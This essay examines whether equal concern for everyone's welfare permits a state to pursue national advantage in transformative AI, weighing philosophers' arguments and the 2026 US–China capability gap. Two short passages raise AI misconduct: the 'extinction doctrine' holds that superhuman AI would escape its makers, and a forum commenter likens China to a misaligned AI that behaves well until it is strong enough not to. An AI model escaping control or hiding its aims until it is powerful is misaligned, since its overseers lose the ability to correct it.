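# Equal concern for everyone's welfare and the pursuit of national advantage in transformative AI

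## What national priority in advanced AI means, and why its ethics is disputed

National priority in artificial intelligence (AI) is a state's policy of giving its own citizens' interests extra weight in decisions about who controls the technology and who gains from it. Governments show the same preference in trade, defence and public health, but it is more contentious in AI because many researchers and officials expect the technology to shift power between states, and because companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable systems. The computer scientist Aditya Vashistha writes in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026) that the rest of the world has little say in how AI develops.

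May a government seek AI supremacy for its own citizens if every human being counts equally? On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. American officials defend such limits as protection for Americans. The limits also harm people in China who would have used software running on those chips, most of whom threaten nobody. Someone who thinks a Chinese person's interests matter as much as an American's has to decide whether the restriction is still right.

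### What equal weight means

Impartialism is the view that a person's interests count the same whatever their nationality. The best-known impartialist theory is utilitarianism, which holds that the right act or policy is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing. Other impartialists accept limits on the pursuit of that total, such as rights that no government may violate even for a large gain. Longtermism, which an impartialist may or may not accept, is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, often most, in deciding what to do now. A longtermist will care less about which country profits from AI this decade than about whether the first owners of AI could lock in the world's rulers or values for centuries.

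An example with invented numbers shows how equal weight differs from national priority. Suppose an AI policy adds ten units of wellbeing to the life of each of about 340 million Americans and takes one unit from each of the other 7.9 billion people. The total gain is 3.4 billion units and the total loss is 7.9 billion, so a utilitarian rejects the policy. A government that practises national priority gives the American gains extra weight, and would accept the policy if that weight were above about 2.3. But if the average loss abroad were below 0.43 units, the utilitarian would also prefer the policy to doing nothing. If foreigners gained too, the remaining disagreement would be over whether another policy would have served them better.

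Giving everyone's welfare equal weight therefore does not by itself make it wrong for a government to work for its own people. An impartialist may oppose a bid for AI supremacy because most of humanity lives outside the winning country, or may accept it because the world goes better when each state looks after its own population. Some actively support it because they believe the leading state would treat everyone, including foreigners, better than its rivals would.

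### Four things a state may want

The disagreement is hard to follow because "winning" at AI can mean several things. Transformative AI is AI that changes economies and military power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A state that expects it may have any of four goals, each more ambitious than the last.

1. Safety from attack. The state wants to protect its people from a rival's AI-assisted cyberattacks or weapons. In principle every state can have this at once, though some defences look like threats from the other side. A missile shield good enough to stop a nuclear reply, for instance, would free its owner to strike first.
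2. First call on the benefits. The state wants its citizens to get new medicines, income and services earlier than others, or on better terms. Foreigners lose time or a share of the gains, but not necessarily anything they already had. A state can pursue this with little AI of its own, by buying access.
3. A lead. The state wants more capable AI than its rivals have, by a margin that may be small or temporary. Only one state can be in front, even if all of them grow richer and safer.
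4. Decisive strategic advantage. The state wants a superiority so great that it could dominate all rivals if it chose. Everyone else would then depend on its restraint, whether or not it ever used the power.

A state can reach one of these steps without the others. A small country may be safe without leading at anything, and a leading country may give away the benefits of its lead. Most Chinese AI companies already do something like this with their products, publishing their best models for anyone to download and build on, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

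The fourth step also differs from the arrangement that might follow it. Under unipolar control, one state, or a group acting through it, holds decisive power over advanced AI. Under shared control, several states hold AI power or must agree on its use, through a joint project, a treaty or a balance of power. A state with a decisive advantage could in theory hand its power to a shared body, which is one reason that state's character matters so much to the argument.

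Officials often defend one step by appeal to another. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used for cyberattacks, The Straits Times reported. He was arguing from the first step to the third, and the argument may be sound, since a defender with the stronger model can find weaknesses in its own systems before an attacker does. But it does not show how large the lead has to be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking this of people in Washington who wanted the US further ahead before it slowed down for safety. No one had a clear answer, and she infers from the range of existing policies that the working answer is "the larger, the better". The people she spoke to wanted room for caution rather than domination,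 but a policy of seeking the largest possible lead has no stopping point short of the fourth step.

### The United States and China in late 2026

The United States leads China in advanced AI. Epoch AI, which combines many test results into a single index of capability, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. In its data, which run to December 2025, Chinese models trail by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Later estimates are similar. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind in April. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates a gap of six to seven months on public releases, and suggests adding about two more because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months. The gap may soon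 widen. Ahmed's (2026) *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a possible lag of up to nine months, and points to export controls and an American crackdown on copying.

On other measures, the two countries look almost level. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave around 3% in October. The gap varies widely with the test used. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a university mathematics contest, but on PortBench, a software-engineering test that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. Tests on which every strong model scores close to 100% cannot show how far apart the models are,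 and even a small difference in score may take months to close. On tests DeepSeek chose itself, its model was only two months behind. CAISI belongs to one of the two competing countries, but it fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, and its estimate agrees with Epoch AI's. A lead of six to nine months is therefore better supported.

In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their statements side by side. The wording is nearly identical, though the American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Bessent expected the talks to cover how to test models before release and how to keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should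 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said both had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Bessent also said that it would not affect the competition for supremacy. So far the two states have agreed to discuss shared dangers, which belong to the first step of the ladder, and nothing in these accounts limits how far up the ladder either state may go.

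### Whether a lead can become decisive

How much a lead in AI matters morally depends largely on whether it could turn into domination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Adherents of one, the dominance doctrine, think that the first state to build AI far beyond human ability will gain decisive power. They expect AI systems to take over AI research, so that the pace of progress depends on the best system available and the leader pulls away. The leader would then use its AI to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks able to disable a rival's nuclear forces or drone swarms too large to resist. Finally, it would neutralise its rivals, or merely threaten to, and stop their AI programmes for good.

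People in this camp worry about a lead of months because automated research could turn it into a lead of years. Suppose that automated research makes progress ten times faster, and that the leader reaches that point seven months before its rival. By the time the rival gets there, the leader has made seventy months' worth of progress at the old speed, nearly six years, though the rival is still only seven months behind on the calendar. The argument is sensitive to the tenfold figure, which is only an assumption. With a speed-up of one and a half times, the same head start would be worth ten and a half months.

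The opposite view is that AI will spread as earlier technologies did. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that electricity and cars made some inventors and firms rich but hardly changed the balance of power, and every developed country ended up with both. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, where a country that is behind still has a somewhat worse aircraft. On this account, a lead is decisive only if AI improves itself so quickly that a country months behind ends up eras behind. Amadori and colleagues describe a similar view, held by a broad group of experts, which they call the replacement doctrine. These experts expect AI to take over much human work and perhaps to concentrate wealth, without giving any one state the military means to prevail over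 all others.

Alexander wrote when GPT-5 was still hypothetical, and his comparison with cars has a weak point. AI research is mostly software work, as ChinaTalk observes, so a model that can program on its own can help build its successor, whereas a car cannot design the next car. The first step of the dominance argument could therefore still hold, but this does not prove it. Research also needs chips, electricity and time for experiments, so faster programming may only mean longer waits for computing power.

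The present competition gives some evidence of how leads behave while people still direct the research. The top American laboratories have about sixteen times the computing power of their Chinese rivals. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank whose work ChinaTalk reports, calculates from past trends that this alone should give them a lead of about thirteen months, or little more than three months for each doubling of computing power. It estimates that Chinese developers win back about half of the lead through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. Both findings favour the gradual view, since a large advantage in resources produces only a modest lead and rivals can recover part of it. This could change. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users to hinder copying, and a company that kept its best system entirely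 to itself would leave rivals little to copy. Even Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic of talk about an AI race whom Amadori and colleagues quote, calls it plausible that AI could at some point allow a leader to hold its advantage indefinitely.

Adherents of Amadori and colleagues' remaining camp, the extinction doctrine, also expect rapid progress but deny that anyone would stay in control of the result. They expect that AI far more capable than humans would escape its makers, so the state that won the race would lose along with everyone else. Alexander argues that a lead is decisive only in scenarios where AI changes too fast for its makers to test and correct it, so a person who wants to race because of those scenarios cannot consistently treat safety as a minor delay. The ethical case for a lead must be consistent too. A government that justifies its lead by the danger that a rival will gain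 decisive power cannot also assure foreigners that its own lead is ordinary commercial competition.

As of late 2026, no state has a decisive advantage, and whether one is attainable depends mainly on how much AI speeds up its own development. Nobody has measured that for the systems that would matter, and moral argument cannot supply the answer. Impartialists also need evidence on other questions that moral argument cannot answer. The conduct of earlier dominant powers is a better guide to how a dominant power will treat people who have no vote in it, and economists can estimate how much good an extra dollar or a new drug does in a poor country. The judgment that one state is more benevolent than another also needs checking, because the people who make it are often citizens of the state they favour. Psychologists have studied how fairly such people can judge their own side.

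## Moral argument: what equal weight for everyone allows a state to do for its own citizens

The simplest moral case against national priority in AI has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Each person's interests count equally, whatever that person's nationality.
2. National priority gives foreigners' interests less weight than the same interests of citizens.
3. A policy that gives some people's interests less weight is wrong, unless the policy as a whole serves everyone's interests, counted equally.
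4. So national priority in AI is wrong, unless it serves everyone's interests, counted equally.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Almost no moral philosopher now rejects the first premise, and the second only describes what national priority is, so the dispute is about the third. Some people accept it and think national priority passes the test. Partialists think the test is a mistake, because they believe special ties, such as the bond between citizens, can justify giving some people extra weight even if humanity as a whole gains nothing from it.

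### From a burning palace to the duties of governments

The most famous illustration of impartialism comes from the English philosopher William Godwin's *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice*, first published in 1793. The palace of Fénelon, archbishop of Cambrai, is on fire, and a rescuer can save either the archbishop or his valet. Godwin would save Fénelon, even if the valet were his own brother or father, because Fénelon is about to write a book that will improve the lives of thousands of readers. He asked what "magic" there is in the pronoun "my" that should overturn an impartial judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* recounts a version in which the person left to die is a chambermaid who is also the rescuer's mother.

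Godwin's story is a poor guide to the conduct of states. Most of its horror comes from the bond between parent and child, and a trade minister has no such bond with 340 million citizens, nearly all of them strangers. Godwin also thought that some people had more worth than others, regardless of the good they did, so he did not give everyone equal weight even though he gave no one extra weight for being close to him.

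Later in the same chapter, Godwin made a concession that matters more here. He allowed that in ordinary cases people may provide for their own families before strangers, because somebody has to decide which of the needy each giver will look after. He accepted this argument only "with great caution" and thought that any more urgent need overrode it.

Nearly a century later, the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick considered the question for governments in *The Elements of Politics*, using immigration as his case. Under what he called the national ideal, a government's duty is to promote the interests of people who share a nationality. It decides whether to admit foreigners and their goods solely by that standard, though it may not attack other states or encroach on them. Under the cosmopolitan ideal, a government keeps order in the territory it has inherited from history, but may not reserve that territory's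 natural advantages for any one part of the human race. Sidgwick thought the cosmopolitan ideal was "perhaps the ideal of the future". For the present, he mostly sided with the national ideal in the interest of humanity at large, because patriotic feeling held societies together and no wider sentiment was yet strong enough to replace it.

The national ideal would let a state keep its best AI for its own people, but not use it to encroach on others. The cosmopolitan ideal gives foreigners a less obvious claim to AI than to land, because chip factories, unlike land, have to be built. David Miller, in *The Political Philosophy of Henry Sidgwick*, argues that readers have forgotten Sidgwick's politics because he gave so much weight to common sentiments when he applied the principle of utility. Miller's examples include colonialism. A theorist who treats the feelings of powerful nations as fixed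 will tend to conclude that impartial reasoning endorses what those nations already do.

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning must wade in, even if it muddies their clothes, and the duty is the same if the child is ten thousand miles away. Singer wrote while nine million refugees from East Bengal lacked food, shelter and medical care. Britain had given them £14.75 million, and had already committed over £275 million to developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner. By Singer's principle, a government that could, at little expense, give a poor country an AI tool for diagnosing tuberculosis does wrong if it keeps the tool to itself.

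### Partiality that passes an impartial test

Singer allows some partiality in *Outsiders* (2004; a different version appears in his 2002 book *One World*). He proposes that we accept a special duty only if there are impartial reasons for people to have it. Feeling strongly that a duty exists is not enough, because many people once found duties to their own race as obvious as duties to their own country.

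The test relies on a distinction between two levels of moral thinking, which Singer takes from the philosopher R. M. Hare. At the everyday level, people follow simple principles, such as caring for their own children, because they seldom have time to work out every consequence and would often get the answer wrong under pressure. At the critical level, in calmer moments, they ask which everyday principles do the most good for everyone. A mother can therefore favour her child without thinking about humanity, and an impartialist can approve. Singer's evidence comes from the early Israeli kibbutzim, or socialist collectives. The more radical ones raised children communally and discouraged parents from showing special love for their own, but mothers crept into the nursery at night to hold their sleeping children. Suppressing that attachment would have serious drawbacks and probably leave the children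 worse off. Racial loyalty fails the test because it has led to terrible crimes and societies have shown that they can weaken it.

This reply helps governments less than it helps parents. A ministry that restricts chip exports has months and a staff to study the effects, so it cannot claim that it had to decide quickly. Hare's other worry, that people judge badly when they are personally involved, applies to officials who want their own country to win. But that worry supports rules that protect foreigners from biased calculation, and "put your own citizens first" does the opposite.

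Robert Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, has a reply that suits governments better. He assumes that everyone has general duties towards everyone else, and argues that people carry out many of these duties better by dividing them up. If a hundred bathers all swim out to one drowning man, they will get in each other's way, so a beach appoints a lifeguard. A hospital gives each patient a particular doctor instead of a little of every doctor's time. Goodin argues that national borders similarly assign each person to a government responsible for protecting them. On this view, a government's duty to its citizens is its share of the general duties.

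Goodin supports this by arguing that if fellow citizens simply mattered more, a state would have to be more careful about harming them than about harming foreigners. International law, which he uses as a rough guide to settled moral opinion, is often stricter about harm to foreigners. A government may conscript its own citizens but not foreigners. It may dam a river to the disadvantage of people downstream, unless they live across a border. The United States capped the liability of nuclear operators at $560 million, but the cap would not have bound Canadians if a meltdown at the Fermi reactor in Detroit had polluted their country. Similarly, a legislature that limited the liability of AI companies could ask its own voters to accept that limit, since they share in what the industry earns, but it would have no standing to ask the same of people abroad.

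Goodin's system works only if every person has a competent protector and every state has the resources to do its part. When people have no protector, as with refugees, all states share responsibility for them. When a state has too many people and too little money, the others should help it. He thinks these conditions are so poorly met that giving priority to compatriots is often, "perhaps ordinarily", wrong. Singer makes the same point by noting that $1,000 would barely support a family in one's own country for a month, but was three times the average annual income in some other countries.

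### How far up the ladder a division of labour reaches

Goodin wrote about rivers, refugees and aid, but his model also applies to the ladder of four goals in AI, from safety to decisive strategic advantage.

Equal concern for everyone's welfare most clearly supports a state's efforts to keep its own citizens safe. A government knows its own power grid and hospitals and answers to the people who depend on them. If every state guards its own networks against AI-assisted attack, everyone is protected, and one country's repairs take nothing from its neighbour. This argument does not cover defences that also threaten the neighbour, such as a missile shield. Some countries are too poor to defend themselves, and stronger states share a duty to help them, for instance by reporting the flaws that their own AI models find in widely used software.

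Equal concern for everyone's welfare only partly supports giving a state's own citizens first call on AI's benefits. Each health ministry is probably the best body to deliver a new drug to its own clinics, but that does not determine who should own the drug or which country should get it first. A doctor who locked up a hospital's medicines for her own patients would not be dividing labour with her colleagues. How much good wider sharing of AI's gains would do is a question for welfare economics.

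Only one state can have the lead, but this is not in itself an objection to seeking it, since a beach may need only one lifeguard. A lifeguard, however, protects everybody in the water, while a state that seeks a lead for its own citizens' sake wants the position without that duty to everyone else. Goodin's reasoning could support a lead if the leading state also used it to benefit others, perhaps by testing dangerous systems and publishing what it found. It cannot support a rule that every capable state should try to get ahead, because all but one would fail and each would have had a reason to cut its safety work short. Goodin compares states to lawyers, who may press their clients' claims hard provided that everyone has a lawyer. But lawyers argue in front of a judge, and no judge has authority over the United States and China.

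In an essay on public morality, Sidgwick held that the same basic principles govern states and individuals, but that states need a wider right of self-protection because they have no common government above them. This supports a state that seeks a lead in transformative AI out of fear, but it justifies only as large a lead as protection requires.

Decisive strategic advantage may end the division of labour. Suppose one state could disable any rival's weapons, power stations and communications whenever it chose. Other governments might go on running schools and hospitals, but none could protect its citizens from the dominant state. If that state were the United States, 7.9 billion people would lack that protection, compared with about 6.8 billion if it were China.

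Luxembourg already could not hold off a nuclear power on its own, but its citizens do not seem to lack a protector, because it has allies and the great powers check one another. A small state harmed by one great power can look to another for help. Once a single state had a decisive advantage, small states would have nobody else to turn to.

The dominant state could instead take on the job of protecting everyone. Critics raised a similar possibility against Goodin, pointing out that his model might allow a poor country to volunteer as a rich one's colony. He replied that his model would allow this only if the colony's people had no very strong interest in governing themselves and the colonial power truly promoted their interests instead of exploiting them. A state with decisive AI power would have to meet the same conditions, although nobody would have volunteered. If it did, it would owe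 foreigners the same care as its citizens and would no longer be practising national priority. So a division of labour between states cannot justify seeking decisive advantage for one's own people. Whether an impartialist should still prefer a good state's dominance to a bad one's is a separate question.

### Special ties as a reason in themselves

Partialists do not think that loyalty needs an impartial justification. As Jeff McMahan explains in *The Limits of National Partiality*, they can hold this view without denying that people are equal. All children may have the same worth, yet a father has reasons to feed his own daughter that he does not have to feed a stranger's, because how one person should treat another depends on the relationship between them as well as on the other person's worth.

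Philosophers disagree about which relationships justify partiality. Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing a relationship for its own sake involves seeing it as a source of special responsibilities. Thomas Hurka, in *The justification of national partiality* (1997), compares loyalty to a nation with partiality towards a spouse or child, and bases it on a shared history of doing good together. Citizens who have built a public health service share such a history, though less of one than most families. McMahan puts nationality somewhere between family, where nearly everyone approves of partiality, and race, where nearly everyone condemns it. He rejects the idea that people may favour whomever they care about most, since a racist could say the same. Shared history is a better basis because it does not depend on feelings, but it fits citizenship only loosely. A foreign nurse who has worked in a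 country for thirty years has more of that history than a citizen who grew up abroad.

András Miklós (2009) argues in *Nationalist Criticisms of Cosmopolitan Justice* that even if political communities produce goods that are valuable in themselves, partialists still have to show how those goods can override the claims of outsiders.

None of this refutes the partialists. Most people accept their view about families, and if it is true of nations to any degree, the third premise of the argument against national priority is false as it stands. But a tie that justifies favouritism in one kind of decision may not justify it in another. Miller (2005) lets a state give its members' interests extra weight when it provides resources or protects people from a third party, and he separates these positive duties from other kinds. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* argues that shared nationality,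 like some other relationships, gives reasons for partiality only in particular contexts or over particular goods. A teacher, for example, may give her own pupils more of her time, but not higher marks in an exam she grades for the whole city. Partialists disagree about whether a state may favour its own citizens when its actions harm foreigners. F. M. Kamm and Hurka each argue that soldiers should give extra weight to collateral harm to their own country's civilians, a claim that *Partiality and Weighing Harm to Non-Combatants* disputes.

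### Declining to help and imposing a risk

To justify a race for AI supremacy that put everyone else in grave danger, the United States would have to give its own citizens far more weight than foreigners. There are about 23 people outside the country for every American. If the race gave each American some benefit and each foreigner an equal loss, it would be justified only if an American's interests counted more than about 23 times as much as a foreigner's. If Americans stood to gain higher incomes and foreigners stood to lose their lives, the extra weight would have to be far greater.

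A weight of 23 may not sound outlandish. By Singer's figures, the money that supports a family in a rich country for a month equals three years' average income in a poor one, a ratio of 36 to one. Most people still think a rich state may spend the money at home, but this does not mean that they value a compatriot's life 36 times as highly as a foreigner's. A father may pay for his daughter's piano lessons with money that would have protected a stranger's child from malaria, but he may not steal the stranger's mosquito net and sell it to pay for the lessons. People allow each other much more freedom to withhold help than to cause harm, so we can infer very little about a state's right to endanger others from its right to keep its own money.

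Goodin's examples of rivers and factory fumes follow the same pattern, and for good reason. Citizens exposed to a danger usually share in the benefits that come with it and can vote out the government that imposed it, while foreigners can do neither. Singer mentions NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo, in which the allies fought only from the air. They lost nobody in combat, while about 300 Kosovar, 209 Serb and three Chinese civilians died. A ground war might have killed more civilians, so the figures do not prove that the allies weighed lives unequally. But governments that answer only to their own voters have an incentive to shift danger from their own people to others.

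A state cannot avoid putting foreigners at some risk, since every airliner that crosses a border might crash. People accept such risks because they are small, everyone imposes them on everyone else, and the victims' families can claim compensation. A race to build AI that its makers might fail to control is different because only a few countries can take part, and if the AI killed everyone, no one could be compensated.

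Utilitarians do not draw this line between harming and failing to help, so they consider a death from a withheld medicine as bad as a death from an accident. They therefore give a leading state less freedom than partialists do to keep AI's benefits at home, but they may give it more freedom to take risks. If a fast AI programme could be expected to save more lives abroad than it endangered, a utilitarian would accept it without asking the people there. An impartialist who believes in rights would want them to consent, or at least to have some say in the decision.

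Some policies are hard to classify as either declining to help or interfering. A state that refuses to sell its own chips is declining to help. But because the American chip restrictions of November 2026 extend to overseas data centres, they may block a deal between two parties outside the United States. Blocking such a deal is closer to interference than to keeping one's own property, so it needs a stronger defence, such as evidence that the customers would use the chips for attacks.

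### Whether impartialism demands too much of states

In 1800 the clergyman Samuel Parr preached a sermon against Godwin's "universal philanthropy". He argued that our strongest and most lasting feelings are for people close to us, and that morality should not demand what we cannot give. The objection seems even stronger for governments, because one that treated all of humanity as its constituents would probably lose the next election. The strong form of Singer's principle, which he prefers, would require the rich to give until giving more would hurt them as much as it helped the recipients. He still saw a limit, because a country that gave away 40% of its national product might shrink its economy so much that it gave less in total than if it had given 25%.

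Singer replies to Parr that "ought" implies "can", not "is likely to", so a government that is able to act impartially has a duty to do so even if it predicts that it won't. He accepts that preaching a very demanding morality might backfire, in which case impartialists should publicly ask for less. That may be sensible advice for a moralist, but a democratic government can hardly make decisions by a higher standard than the one it states publicly, since voters have to be able to judge what it is doing.

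The charge also has less force against states than against persons, because a person has friends and projects that endless sacrifice would destroy. A state has no private life to lose, and it can spread a cost over millions of taxpayers. Taichi Murakami (2025) credits Goodin with recasting old disputes about utilitarianism by treating it as a guide to public policy instead of private conduct. On the other hand, a government holds its powers in trust, and a trustee who gave the fund away to strangers would betray the beneficiaries. This is a fair limit on generosity with public money, but it does not excuse doing harm, since a trustee may not steal from others to enrich the fund.

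In AI, impartialism mostly calls for restraint. A state can keep its companies, most of its income and its defences, and still refuse to take grave risks with other people's lives. It gives up little through restraint if its rivals do the same, and possibly a great deal if they don't. Sidgwick held that moral obligations between states depend on a reasonable expectation of reciprocity. An impartialist can reach much the same view by looking at the consequences, because a pause that let a less careful rival win the race would protect nobody. But a government can honestly use that excuse for not pausing only if it has offered to stop when the others stop, and has tried to find out whether they would. Washington and Beijing could both make that offer in the dialogue they agreed to hold in September 2026.

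## Moral argument: backing whichever power is most benevolent

An impartialist can support one country's AI supremacy for the sake of everyone, including the people who live outside that country. This is the benevolent-power argument, which holds that impartialists should back the lead of whichever power would treat everyone best. Its steps are:

1. Some power will gain a lead in transformative AI large enough to shape how everyone lives.
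2. The powers that could gain such a lead would treat humanity differently once they had it, and we can tell which would treat humanity best.
3. Helping that power makes it more likely to win, and does no harm along the way that outweighs the gain.
4. An impartialist should choose whatever has the best expected result for everyone.
5. So an impartialist should help that power win.

In Western debate the favoured power is nearly always the United States, alone or with its allies. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* expresses the idea that the more important you think AI will be, the more it matters that the free world gets it first. The AI company Anthropic thinks the US and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop China from evading chip controls and copying American models.

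Utilitarians accept the fourth premise by definition. Impartialists who believe in rights may reject it if foreigners have no say. Most of the dispute is over the other three premises, which are empirical.

Even if all its premises are true, the argument for backing the most benevolent power does not support national priority, because it gives Americans no extra weight. If the United States is the best candidate, a Chinese engineer who accepts the argument should hope that America wins, and may have to stop helping her own country's laboratories. The same would apply to an American if the evidence favoured China. An official who would never switch sides, whatever the evidence, has some other reason for wanting to win. Under national priority, each government backs itself, which produces a race. If all the parties instead accepted the benevolent-power argument and agreed on the facts, they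 would back the same government and its rivals would stand aside. That government would lose the justification for its lead if it used it to enrich its own citizens at the world's expense.

### Whether some power must lead

Nobody yet knows whether a lead in AI can become decisive. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compares AI with the atomic bomb. It mattered enormously who built the bomb first in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made much difference in the Cold War. Whether AI is a race therefore depends on how powerful a weapon it becomes, and on whether the present rivalry is more like the Second World War or the Cold War.

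AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* and Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* both question whether the first to arrive would gain lasting dominance. Some who promote the idea of a decisive race profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting it in newspaper ads, industry papers and congressional hearings. Their interest is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't make it false.

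If neither country can stop the other from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most tasks, an impartialist's choice has much lower stakes than the argument assumes. Erich Grunewald made this point in a forum discussion of American and Chinese AI. He thought people hardly ever choose between AGI "in the US" and AGI "in China". A more realistic choice is whether China gets it six to twelve months after the United States or three to six months after. Even someone who cares a great deal about which country dominates the world may therefore find that export controls delay China's AGI by only a few months.

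People often defend the first premise by saying that if America doesn't build AGI, China will. An older forum thread, *What are the arguments that support China building AGI*, drew little evidence for this claim. The doubts raised there about Chinese ability look weaker now that China's best models trail America's by months. But Chinese developers close much of the gap by distilling American models, so they would probably slow down if American companies did.

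The Chinese government has also put other aims ahead of speed. According to *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a forum post from June 2026, the government declined Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington lifted a ban on them, because it wanted to build up its own chip industry. It publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. If Beijing were certain that the first to build AGI would rule the world, it would probably have bought the chips. But it may expect a longer race, in which the benefit of having its own chip factories outweighs a year's delay.

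The belief that one power must dominate can also be self-fulfilling. If officials in both capitals hold it, each side has a reason to refuse agreements that would prevent dominance. An impartialist therefore has to count shared control among the options, along with dominance by either power.

### Government at home and conduct abroad

When people assume that one power will dominate, those who favour the United States over China mostly compare how the two governments treat their own citizens. Americans can vote out their leaders, criticise them in print and sue them. China has no competitive national elections and no independent courts, and it has detained Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, on a vast scale.

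The American journalist Robert Wright had long argued that a headlong rush to powerful AI was dangerous. In his newsletter Nonzero in February 2026, he set that danger aside and asked whether American dominance would be a good thing if America achieved it. He granted, for the sake of argument, that China's authoritarian system made a Chinese victory a distinct cause for concern, but asked why an American victory should not also be a concern, in a different way.

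Wright judged the two countries by the United Nations Charter's ban on attacking other states. In the first year of his second term, President Trump had launched an unprovoked air attack on Iran and an unprovoked invasion of Venezuela, and he was massing forces for another attack on Iran, which would have been a third violation in 14 months. China, Wright wrote, had not attacked a sovereign nation since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Since then, by his count, the United States had also broken the ban in Grenada (1983), Panama (1989), Serbia (1999) and Iraq (2003), and again in 2020 with an air strike in Iraq that killed ten people, including Iran's top military commander. He left out interventions whose illegality was arguable, such as those in Syria and Libya. He also left out sanctions, though he thought American economic pressure had contributed to the deaths of thousands of Iranian protesters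 and was strangling Cuba.

Wright then imagined an extraterrestrial with no allegiance to either country who has watched the Earth for half a century. A friend asks which nation would do more damage if a new technology suddenly gave it power over the whole planet. "Is it really obvious that the logical answer would be China?" he asked.

Wright thought Americans seldom judge countries this way, partly because the results don't flatter America. After Russia invaded Ukraine, many Americans deplored an autocracy's attack on a democracy, although the invasion was illegal because Ukraine is a sovereign state, not because it is a democracy. Judging governments by their conduct at home also makes China easier to condemn, which suits AI companies that donate to politicians and think tanks. Wright worried about domination by either country and did not conclude that China would be the better master.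 He thought the race added a danger of its own, because the losing side might resort to extreme measures to escape subjugation. He favoured talks with China, leading eventually to some international governance of AI.

Wright's tally counts breaches of the law, which are only a rough guide to harm. The 2020 air strike and the 2003 invasion of Iraq each count as one violation, though the invasion led to a war that killed well over 100,000 people. The bombing of Serbia counts too, although NATO was trying to stop atrocities in Kosovo. The famine caused by China's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961, but it doesn't count because it didn't breach the ban on attacking other states. The tally also leaves out a 1988 clash over a reef in the South China Sea, in which Chinese forces killed 64 Vietnamese.

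A more serious problem is that China has had less opportunity to attack distant countries. *China Derangement Syndrome*, a forum essay defending China's record abroad, points out that China has one overseas military base, in Djibouti, while the United States has more than 700, and that China spends half as much of its national income on its armed forces. These differences could reflect restraint or merely weakness. The essay itself gives the best example of how such a record can mislead. A European in 1895 might have dismissed American industry as no threat, because the United States had a tiny army and had barely left its own continent, but within a few years the United States was dismantling a European empire. One commenter compared China to a misaligned AI that behaves well until it is strong enough not to, and cited the slogan "hide your strength, bide your time", which is associated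 with Deng Xiaoping's foreign policy. Good behaviour by a weaker state is poor evidence of how it would behave with overwhelming power. The United States built its record with far more power, so that record is better evidence, though much of it is bad.

If the winner left other governments in place but coerced them, its past conduct abroad would be a better guide to its behavior than its treatment of people under its own government. If it ruled the world directly, its treatment of people under its own government would matter more. But foreigners would not have the rights that Americans have at home, so the history of colonies would be a closer guide than either country's domestic politics.

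### The case for the United States

The strongest reply to Wright is that free institutions make errors easier to notice and correct. This reply does not depend on American foreign policy having been good. Journalists can expose a disastrous war, courts can stop an illegal order, and voters can replace the people responsible. A dominant power will make mistakes, so an impartialist might prefer one that can learn from them, even if its past is bloodier. For example, Wright could publish a list of his government's crimes under his own name. In the thread on whether China would build AGI, one participant asked whether people in China could openly discuss the idea that America might be the better steward of global safety. Another, who had taught at a Chinese university, replied that Westerners underestimate how much Chinese people can discuss. He said the list of banned topics was short but included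 criticism of the Communist Party and its leader, the kind of criticism that would matter most if that party ran the world.

These institutions also limit leaders in the meantime. A president who wanted to use AI to seize permanent power would need officials, companies, judges and soldiers to cooperate, and some of them would refuse or talk to the press. Grunewald argued that China's control of the media makes the world less likely to hear about a dangerous accident or a reckless decision in an AI project. People in other countries need that information as much as citizens do.

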